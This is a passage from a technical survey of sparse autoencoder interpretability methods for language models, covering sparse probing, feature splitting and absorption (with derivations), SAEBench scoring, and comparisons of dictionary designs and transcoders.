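Kantamneni and colleagues use the activation at the last token of each text instead of averaging, so their scores depend on how texts end. They measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the category above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One latent reached an AUC of 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop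 and the human ones with a space. Another latent scored about 0.99 on each of three news topics. It can't represent all three, and the paper explains the scores by suggesting that the latent tracks text length.

These examples come from tests of one latent at a time, so setting $k = 1$ does not prevent them. The only safeguard is to check which tokens the winning latent fires on.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

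Sparse probing can also test whether SAEs make better classifiers than existing methods, which was the main question for Kantamneni's team. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and encoded them with JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents from the public Gemma Scope collection. Their SAE probes used the top 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained directly on the activations.

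To keep the comparison fair, they chose a method for each dataset as a practitioner would, by taking the one with the best score on validation data. They then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test scores.

With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. But SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain when training sets were small (down to two examples), when classes were very uneven, or when up to half the labels were flipped at random. The main results for plentiful,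 scarce, uneven and mislabelled data also held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with TopK dictionaries.

SAE probes also performed worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One cause can be seen in a latent for "living room", which tracks the English phrase rather than the concept. It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

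Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether taking the maximum explained the advantage. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes used the maximum. The second comparison favored the SAE probes, because the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team also tried an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and compared the better version of each type of probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

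Karvonen and colleagues accept that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. They keep sparse probing in the suite because they regard it as "diagnostic in nature", a way to find out what a dictionary contains. This defence is sound, though limited. An ordinary probe learns from labels and can use any direction in the activation space, so it can detect the past tense even if a dictionary splits it badly across latents. Even Kantamneni's team suggest that a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. A result for probes on 16 or 128 latents also has little bearing on whether any one of those latents cleanly marks a category.

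The ordinary probe is more useful for diagnosing a latent's low score than as a competing method. If the probe detects the past tense with an accuracy of 0.95 and the best latent reaches 0.70, the model represents the category in a linearly readable form, but the dictionary has no good single latent for it. If the probe reaches only 0.60, a low score for the latent is little evidence about the dictionary. SAEBench also runs the same test on the raw coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's activations as a baseline. These score 0.65, and all its SAEs score significantly higher. But a latent that tracks text length can also score well above this baseline, so a high score is evidence of a clean single latent only when the latent's precision and recall, measured token by token on ordinary text, are also high.

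## Feature splitting and feature absorption

A latent can fire almost only on members of a category and still miss many of them. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that fires on all plural nouns. A larger dictionary might instead have one latent for plurals that end in "-s" and another for irregular plurals such as "children", "mice" and "feet". This is *feature splitting*, the division of one category among several narrower latents. Each latent still fires only on plurals, and a researcher who finds both can detect the whole category.

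The wider dictionary could also keep a general plural latent and add a latent for the word "children", whose decoder direction contains both the plural and the word's meaning. The general latent then fires on "mice", "feet" and "houses" but not on "children". This is *feature absorption*, which Matryoshka dictionaries are meant to prevent. A general latent fails to fire on some instances because a more specific latent carries its content there. The reconstruction of "children" still includes the plural, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the gap. The general latent's strongest examples are also all plurals, so anyone who looked only at those would label it "plural" and miss the exception.

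Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, later presented at NeurIPS 2025. They regard splitting as mostly harmless but absorption as a fault, because its exceptions look arbitrary. We can predict where a latent for plurals in "-s" will fire, but to predict where a latent affected by absorption will fire, we would first have to know which words have latents of their own.

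### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the direction for the plural and $\mathbf{c}$ is the direction for whatever else distinguishes "children". Ignoring everything else in the activations, suppose that other plural nouns produce $\mathbf{p}$ and "children" produces $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$.

A dictionary with separate latents has the decoder directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. On "children", both latents fire with strength 1, so L0 and the unweighted L1 penalty are both 2.

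A dictionary with absorption keeps $\mathbf{p}$ as the plural latent's direction but gives the "children" latent the direction $(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, which again has length one. On "children" this latent fires alone with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}} = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} .$$

The reconstruction is perfect, as before, but L0 is now 1 and L1 is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. On all other plurals the two dictionaries behave identically, with one latent firing at strength 1.

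If "children" makes up a share $q$ of all plural tokens, the dictionary with separate latents has a mean L0 on plural tokens of $(1-q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot 2 = 1 + q$. Absorption lowers the mean L0 to 1 and the mean L1 from $1 + q$ to $1 + (\sqrt{2} - 1)q$. It therefore increases sparsity without making reconstruction worse, and the training loss has no term that favours the separate latents a linguist would prefer.

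The plural latent also needs encoder weights that keep it from firing on "children". With all biases at zero, the following rows work:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{plural}} = \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{children}} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c} .$$

On an ordinary plural, the pre-activations are $\mathbf{w}_{\text{plural}} \cdot \mathbf{p} = 1$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{children}} \cdot \mathbf{p} = 0$. On "children", they are $(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}) = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c} \cdot (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}) = \sqrt{2}$. The plural latent's encoder row therefore excludes "children", while its decoder direction is still exactly the plural. The "children" latent's encoder row detects only the word, but its decoder direction writes the word and the plural together.

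Training can reach this arrangement gradually, as Chanin and colleagues prove for a family of dictionaries in which the general latent's encoder row is $\mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ and the specific latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$. Here $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$, and the two latents' strengths on "children" add up to $2 - \delta$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty. The sum ends at 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ because Chanin and colleagues do not fix the decoder direction's length at one. If the length is fixed at one, the sum is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ increases.

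A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption can still improve its reconstruction. Representing "children" with one latent instead of two lets the dictionary use the other to represent something else about the token. Chanin's team also found absorption in a small BatchTopK dictionary trained on artificial data with 12 features, one of which occurred only together with another.

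Their main toy model has four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space, and a ReLU dictionary with four latents. The first feature is present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary learned a separate latent for each. The team then restricted the second feature to inputs that contained the first, keeping its overall frequency at 5%, so $q = 0.2$. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both features. In a companion post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the merged latent fires at 1.42 on inputs with both features, close to the derived value of $\sqrt{2}$.

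Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, so an obvious remedy is to tie the weights, forcing the two to be equal. This worked in the toy model, but the follow-up post *Broken Latents* reports that dictionaries with tied weights still seemed to suffer from absorption or something like it on Gemma-2-2B. The post traces one failure of tied weights to toy dictionaries with fewer latents than true features. This shortage also leads to feature hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features.

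### First letters as a test case

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real dictionaries using a seemingly trivial category, the first letter of a token. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, then gave a new word whose first letter the model had to name. The researchers studied the activation at the new word, before the model answered.

This task is useful because a program can label every token in the vocabulary by its first letter, without annotator error. When an "S" latent fails to fire on a word that begins with S, the label is not at fault, but the language model may not represent that word's first letter. To check for this, the team also trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for words that the probe got right and the latent missed.

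They ran the test on Gemma-2-2B using all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own dictionaries on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B, using the L1 penalty, and Llama 3.2 1B, using both L1 and TopK.

For each letter, Chanin's team took the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. Choosing it by k-sparse probing with $k = 1$ gave nearly the same results. No dictionary's letter latents matched the probes' F1. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with high L0. The average F1 was highest at an intermediate L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. They warn against treating this as the right sparsity because the best L0 differs from letter to letter. For a rare letter like Z, it was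 the lowest L0 they had.

Low recall alone doesn't prove absorption, so they examined one case closely. In a 16,000-latent dictionary at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, one latent had an F1 of 0.81 for words that begin with S. It did not fire on "short", but a second latent that responds to the various spellings of "short" did. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the main latent adds on other words.

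Next they checked whether the model actually relies on this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l ,$$

where $g_l$ is the raw score (the logit) that the model gives to letter $l$ as its answer and $y$ is the correct letter. To keep the dictionary's own errors from affecting the answer, they added the missing part of the activation back to each reconstruction. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. They then removed the component along the S probe from the "short" latent's decoder direction and repeated the experiment, and the large effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model was getting the letter of "short" from the word's own latent, and specifically from the part of it that points in the S direction.

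To count such cases, they first identified each letter's main latents. A letter could have several because of splitting, as in one dictionary that had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L". They then searched for words that the probe classified correctly but on which no main latent fired. A word counted as a case of absorption if zeroing one other latent had an effect at least 1.0 larger than zeroing any other, and that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Every dictionary showed some absorption, with higher rates at lower L0 and in wider dictionaries. The count is conservative because it leaves out words on which several latents together represent the letter or the main latent fires weakly.

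### The SAEBench absorption score

Zeroing latents works only while the information about the letter is still at the word's own position. In Gemma-2-2B, attention moves this information to the answer's position at around layer 18. After that, zeroing a latent at the word has almost no effect, whether or not the latent had absorbed the letter. The original metric therefore stops at layer 17. To test every layer, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the zeroing step and measured how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This also saves computing time, but a high score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed content.

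Their version starts with the same kind of probe, a logistic regression for each letter, trained on 80% of the tokens made up of English letters. The probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length one, represents the letter. The best single latent from k-sparse probing is the first main latent. They then raise $k$ from 1 to 10, one step at a time, and count each new latent as a main latent if it improves the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. The rule is meant to include latents that split a letter between them, like the two L latents, for which Chanin and colleagues saw F1 jump by about 0.08 at $k = 2$. For letters without a split, each extra latent raised F1 by less than 0.01.

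A latent $i$ with strength $a_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ contributes $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$ to the letter direction. A test token receives an absorption score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents together contribute less of the letter direction than the activation contains.
3. Other latents with positive contributions make up at least a set fraction of what the activation contains.

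Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents on such a token, and $A$ the total contribution of the absorbing latents, the ones that the third condition counts. The token's absorption score is the absorbing latents' share of the two totals together:

$$\frac{A}{A + M} .$$

Suppose the activation for "short" contains 9 units of the S direction. The main latents contribute 2 units, the absorbing latents contribute 6, and the reconstruction omits the last one. The second condition holds because 2 is less than 9, and the third holds because 6/9 is above any reasonable threshold. The token's score is $6/(6 + 2) = 0.75$. The dictionary's score is the mean over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If 10 of 100 such tokens score 0.75 and the rest score 0, the dictionary scores 0.075. SAEBench plots one minus this number, here 0.925, so that higher is better, as in its other tests.

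The published settings make the third condition very weak. The minimum fraction is 0, the minimum cosine similarity with the probe is −1, and the number of absorbing latents can be as large as the dictionary. Any latent outside the main set that points even slightly towards the letter counts. For example, an activation might have 8 units of the S direction, with the main latents contributing 7, thirty unrelated latents adding 0.05 each, and some others subtracting a total of 0.5. The token's score is then $1.5/(1.5 + 7)$, or about 0.18, although no specific latent has replaced the main latents in representing the letter. Small differences between dictionaries could come from these unrelated contributions, especially at high L0, where more latents fire on each token.

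The formula also ignores false positives. It covers only tokens that begin with the letter, so a main latent that fired on every token could get a perfect score.

### When the general latent still fires

In the derivation, the general latent is either on or off. In the toy model, it also fired weakly when Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the first feature vary around 1. A merged latent reconstructs its two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't match a change in only one of them, and the general latent makes up the difference.

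| True strength, general feature | True strength, specific feature | General latent | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is partial absorption. The original metric would miss the second and third rows because the general latent is still on. Karvonen and colleagues found such cases common enough in real dictionaries to justify a score between 0 and 1. In the second row, the general latent supplies about 0.22 of the general feature and the merged latent supplies the rest, so the absorption score is about 0.78. For someone using the latent as a detector, the original all-or-nothing count may be more useful, because a strength of 0.22 still counts as a detection if the cut-off is low enough.

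The derivation also assumes that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. This holds for "children" but not for "sheep", which can be singular. A "sheep" latent that always wrote the plural would introduce an error whenever the word was singular. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tests a mild violation of this assumption, in which the specific feature occurs with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. With a weak L1 penalty, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.61 instead of 1. With a penalty four times as strong, it didn't fire at all in those cases. A plural latent could therefore still fail to fire on some words that are usually but not always plural, if the dictionary is sparse enough.

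### When neither category contains the other

"Children" is a clear subcategory of plural nouns. Plurals and pronouns only overlap, since "they" and "we" belong to both categories, but "she" is not a plural and "houses" is not a pronoun. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, argue that absorption in real dictionaries looks more like this kind of overlap than like a hierarchy. They repeated the first-letter test on 36 of the ReLU and TopK dictionaries that Karvonen's team had trained on Gemma-2-2B.

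In a TopK dictionary with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens that begin with S. Other latents had absorbed 486 of them, and a single latent accounted for 306 of those. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with S. The main S latent was also imprecise. Across the dictionaries, letter latents tended to fire on words with the letter near the start, and the one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

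The team found 7,067 absorbing latents. In no case did the main latent fire on at least 70% of the tokens where the absorbing latent fired. This partly follows from the definition of absorption. A latent counts as absorbing because it fires where the main latent does not, so even a latent that fired only on "short" would fall below the 70% threshold once it had fully absorbed the S latent's role on that word. It is more informative that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't begin with the letter. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", the last of which does not start with H.

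This weakens the simple picture in which a child feature always implies its parent, but it may not refute the derivation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count each token in the vocabulary once, but common tokens appear far more often in training than rare ones. If "home" is much more frequent than "zuhause" in the training text, a latent that fires on both can also represent "starts with H" and be right nearly every time. The toy result for 95% co-occurrence suggests that this is enough for absorption to occur.

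In their measurements, TopK dictionaries also differ from the derivation. In the derivation, the general latent's pre-activation on "children" drops to zero. In the TopK dictionaries with $k = 20$, the main latent's pre-activation was still positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower letter latent fired. In those cases the encoder had only partly cancelled the letter, and the main latent stayed off because 20 other latents had larger pre-activations.

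A latent can miss a word for reasons other than absorption. The main B latent missed 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, but another latent had absorbed the letter in only one of them. The model seems to encode the first letter of these verbs weakly. Some very sparse ReLU dictionaries had no proper letter latents, and their many misses had little to do with absorption. Across all 36 dictionaries, the miss rate correlated at only 0.15 with the absorption rate. Low recall for a plural latent would therefore not be enough to diagnose absorption without also finding the latent that carries the plural on the missed words.

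A low absorption rate does not always mean better latents. In TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents, when a narrower letter latent fired, the main latents also fired in 41% of cases at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640, where absorption had nearly disappeared. But at an L0 of 640, a letter's first main latent fired on at least half the tokens of each of about nine letters, so it was barely specific to its own letter.

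The term itself is not stable. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one latent for "fruit" replaces the latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". They give each child the direction $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the parent, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is what is special to the child and $\alpha$ is the size of that part. With $k$ children present at once and a cost of $\lambda$ per active latent, separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and reconstruct perfectly. The parent latent alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

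$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two children present, the threshold is 0.5. With only one child present there is no threshold, because the child's latent incurs the same penalty $\lambda$ and leaves no error. A token in running text is normally one word, so for word-level categories this calculation gives the same result as the earlier one, which is that sparsity favours the specific latent over the general one if there are enough latents.

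### From first letters to tense and number

The standard version of this test still uses the first letters of words. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy, measures both splitting and absorption on them. Researchers don't train SAEs to find words that begin with a given letter, so the scores are useful mainly if they carry over to other categories.

We can expect some carry-over to grammatical categories, because the only fact about letters that the derivation uses is that a word implies its first letter. In the same way, "children" implies the plural and "went" implies the past tense. Any dictionary with latents for particular words should therefore be under the same pressure to absorb grammatical content into them.

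The amount of absorption is much harder to predict. A token's first letter never depends on context, but its grammar often does. "Put" can be present or past, and "walked" can be a past tense or a participle. Latents for such words can't absorb a tense without causing errors, so the words that a past-tense latent misses should mostly be unambiguous forms like "went" and "was". In this respect, a first-letter test probably overestimates absorption for English verbs, because none of its words are ambiguous.

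Word frequency also causes a problem with the 0.03 rule. SAEBench draws its letter test from the vocabulary, where every token counts once and a single word is a tiny part of its letter's category. A test of the plural would have to use running text, because grammatical number depends on context, and in running text a few words make up a large part of the category. Suppose a plural latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.85, which gives an F1 of 0.92. If a latent for "people" covers another 6% of plural tokens, adding it raises recall to 0.91 and F1 to 0.95, an improvement of just over 0.03. The rule would then accept the "people" latent as a legitimate split. The score would not count its tokens as absorption, even though the general latent's failure on them is the kind the test was designed to detect.

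Grammatical categories may also lack the single main latent that the test looks for. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) found that compact groups of latents support parts of speech, without a one-to-one match between latents and categories. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports that changing plural latents affects a model's choice of verb more than changing singular ones, and suggests that the model marks only the plural and treats the singular as the default. A singular noun may therefore need no mark of its own, unlike each letter of the alphabet. If so, an absorption test for the singular would look for a latent that the dictionary has no reason to contain, and its misses would not be evidence of absorption.

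## How each design scores on probing and absorption

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Most of their conclusions concern the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, because the seven designs differ most clearly at that width.

The L0 values run from about 20 to 1,000, well beyond the 20 to 200 that researchers normally use. Some dictionaries at the top of this range exceeded their target L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Yu, 2026) reused several public SAEBench dictionaries and measured an L0 of 1,272 for a ReLU dictionary with 65,000 latents, about twice the highest target. The activation it reconstructs has only 2,304 coordinates, so its representation is not very sparse.

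### One-latent probing

With $k = 1$, all the designs beat the 0.65 baseline for single raw coordinates, but their scores are close together and some of the differences may be noise.

Karvonen's team also compared the dictionaries with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The dictionaries' lead over this baseline grows substantially as $k$ rises from 1 to 5. So part of their advantage appears only when the probe can combine several latents, which one would not expect if each category had its own latent.

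The scores depend on what the language model has learned. In a separate check, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. On the random copy, the dictionaries scored close to or below the raw coordinates.

The best-scoring design depends on L0, the number of active latents per token. Matryoshka dictionaries score highest at an L0 between 40 and 200 according to the SAEBench paper, though Karvonen and colleagues' summary of the release describes them as "near best". Bussmann and colleagues also found Matryoshka ahead of the other designs at low L0, and ahead of plain BatchTopK at every L0 they tested. ReLU dictionaries with more than 200 active latents have the highest scores overall. On this test, Matryoshka is the better choice for a researcher who wants 50 active latents per token, and ReLU is better for one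 who doesn't care about sparsity.

The test may favour dense dictionaries. In a dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, an average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens, about once in every thirteen of SAEBench's 128-token texts. At an L0 of 1,272, it fires two or three times per text. The probe uses each latent's average activation over a whole text. For a latent that fires this often, the average varies smoothly from text to text, while for a rare latent it is zero in most texts. ReLU also lets weak activations through, and these may carry some information about the topic that a threshold would remove. This explanation is plausible but has not been established.

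The ReLU result is weak evidence that single latents cleanly track single categories. In the first-letter tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the main latent for a letter in a TopK dictionary with an L0 of 640 also fired on many words that begin with other letters. Such a latent can still raise the accuracy of a classifier with an adjustable cut-off.

### Absorption

The designs differ much more on absorption than on probing. Matryoshka dictionaries have the least absorption and ReLU dictionaries the most. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka leads the other designs by 30–40%. P-annealing consistently beats the gated design, although gated dictionaries reconstruct better.

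In the one case for which Bussmann and colleagues give figures, an L0 of 40 and a width of 65,000, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Both use the same rule to select latents, so the difference comes mostly from Matryoshka's nested loss. The search for each letter's main latents found one per letter in Matryoshka and about three in BatchTopK. BatchTopK therefore also splits letters across latents, and its absorption rate was high even with three latents counted as the letter's own.

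Absorption generally falls as L0 rises, and above an L0 of 200 Matryoshka dictionaries often lose their lead on SAEBench's tests.

In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than the others. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their ReLU training method, and the new dictionaries had the most absorption. They believe the original dictionaries did well because many of their latents were dead. This makes sense, because a dictionary with few live latents has little room for latents that represent particular words, which are the ones that absorb features.

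The scoring rule also changed between the two releases. The December version counted a latent as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40% of the letter direction in the activation, while the published version counts any positive contribution. ReLU dictionaries have more weak false positives than the others, and the new rule counts these, so retraining may not explain the whole reversal.

The table summarises the results for Gemma-2-2B at a width of about 65,000.

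| Design | One-latent probing | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | best or near best at L0 of 40–200 | least |
| BatchTopK | below Matryoshka at every L0 compared | 0.49 at L0 of 40, against 0.05 for Matryoshka |
| TopK, JumpReLU | within the narrow band | between Matryoshka and ReLU |
| P-annealing | within the narrow band | less than gated |
| Gated | within the narrow band | more than P-annealing, less than ReLU |
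| ReLU | highest of all, but only at L0 above 200 | most |

The averaging step can largely explain why a large gap in absorption goes with a small gap in probing. Suppose a latent for French fires on 60 of the 128 tokens in a French text and on none in an English one. If narrower latents absorb half of those 60 tokens, the French latent still fires on 30, and a cut-off still separates the two texts perfectly. In a token-level test, by contrast, a past-tense latent that lost half of its verbs would have a recall of only 0.5.

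SAEBench's probing tasks therefore barely measure feature absorption, the fault that Matryoshka was designed to fix. Matryoshka's small lead on these tasks is a poor guide to how much it would help with tense or number, where every missed word counts as an error.

### What the nested loss does and doesn't prevent

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the nested loss on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature occurs only with its parent. An ordinary dictionary with 20 latents learned parent latents that stopped firing when a child was present, while the parent latents in the Matryoshka dictionary kept firing.

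They also trained dictionaries on a four-layer language model for simple children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on words that refer to girls and women, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on them.

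This result is the closest to a linguistic category in this comparison of designs, because English pronouns mark the same distinction. But it is a single example, which Bussmann's team chose to illustrate absorption.

The team's variations on the design give better evidence that nesting is the cause. The standard version for Gemma-2-2B has five nested lengths: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They trained several alternatives on 200 million tokens each.

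- With three lengths, starting at 8,192 latents, absorption was higher and loss recovered was better.
- With ten lengths, starting at 384 latents, absorption was slightly lower, but loss recovered was much worse.
- With less weight on the smaller reconstructions, the language model's loss was about as good as with BatchTopK, and absorption was higher.

In each case, more pressure on the early latents meant less absorption and a worse reconstruction.

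These results also fit a limitation of the nested loss, which protects a general latent only from latents in later groups. The first 2,048 latents are always used together in reconstruction, so a specific latent among them can still absorb a general one's content without increasing the loss. The most frequent past-tense forms, such as "was" and "said", account for a large share of all past-tense tokens, and their latents could well be in this first group. The nested loss would then not stop them from absorbing the tense. A smaller first group would have less room for these word latents, but it might also have no room for a past-tense latent.

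In the standard version, the errors of the larger reconstructions also adjust the early latents. A variant that blocks this influence showed less absorption at low L0 but had lower probing accuracy.

### Why the smaller model gives a different picture

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction follows the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but probing and absorption results differ substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the language model, since their tests depend on it robustly representing features such as spelling and professions. A model with 160 million parameters probably represents these more weakly, and if it barely encodes a word's first letter, no dictionary design can produce a good latent for that feature. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

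Dead latents may also affect the scores. Yin and Yu counted the latents that fired at least once on their evaluation text. In a JumpReLU dictionary for Pythia-160M with a nominal width of 16,000 and an L0 of 314, only 26% fired, or about 4,300 latents. In a JumpReLU dictionary of the same width for Gemma-2-2B, 96% fired, at an even higher L0. For TopK dictionaries with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 640, the figures were 23% on Pythia-160M and 97% on Gemma-2-2B. Dictionaries of the same width for Pythia-160M can therefore have very different numbers of working latents. This is mainly a problem at high L0, since a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 160 had almost no dead latents.

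Bussmann and colleagues saw something similar on small models trained on chess and Othello games, where the tests check whether latents match facts about the board. Matryoshka did about as well as other designs at an L0 up to 150, and somewhat worse above that. The chess model's activations have only 512 coordinates, so 150 active latents is a large number. The evidence for Matryoshka's advantage is therefore good for one layer of one mid-sized model, and much weaker beyond that.

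### Transcoders against SAEs on MLP outputs

SAEBench's own comparison leaves out transcoders, but Paulo and colleagues ran its probing and absorption tests on SAEs and transcoders for individual MLPs. On Pythia-160M, they compared an SAE that reconstructs the MLP's output with a transcoder and a skip transcoder, which adds a linear bypass. On Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2-2B, they compared only the SAE and the skip transcoder. All of these dictionaries used TopK and were trained on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as SAEBench's.

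The claim in the title of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* is based on a different test. A language model reads examples that activate a latent and describes the latent, and a judge model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. With 32 active latents, the judge was consistently more accurate for skip transcoders than for SAEs: 80.9% versus 70.2% on Pythia-160M, 79.4% versus 71.7% on Llama, and 79.6% versus 75.8% on Gemma. But latents that are easy to describe score well on this test, including a latent that fires only on "said". The test doesn't measure whether a dictionary has a latent for the past tense.

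The results are much less consistent on the tests that concern categories. The table gives percentage scores for most of the layers tested. Higher is better for probing, and lower is better for absorption.

| Model and layer | Probing, SAE | Probing, skip transcoder | Absorption, SAE | Absorption, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 60.3 ± 16.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 2 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 33.5 ± 14.8 |
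| Pythia-160M, 4 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 40.5 ± 17.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 31.3 ± 25.7 |
| Pythia-160M, 8 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | 4.7 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | 42.3 ± 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 27.5 |
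| Llama 3.2 1B, 6 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | 36.0 ± 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 | 72.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | 75.1 ± 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | 52.3 ± 16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 14 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 19.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 10 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 14 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 |

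The paper's introduction says that transcoders improve on SAEs in both absorption and probing, but its results section describes probing as similar, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers, and absorption as similar but noisy. The scores support at most the weaker claims in the results section.

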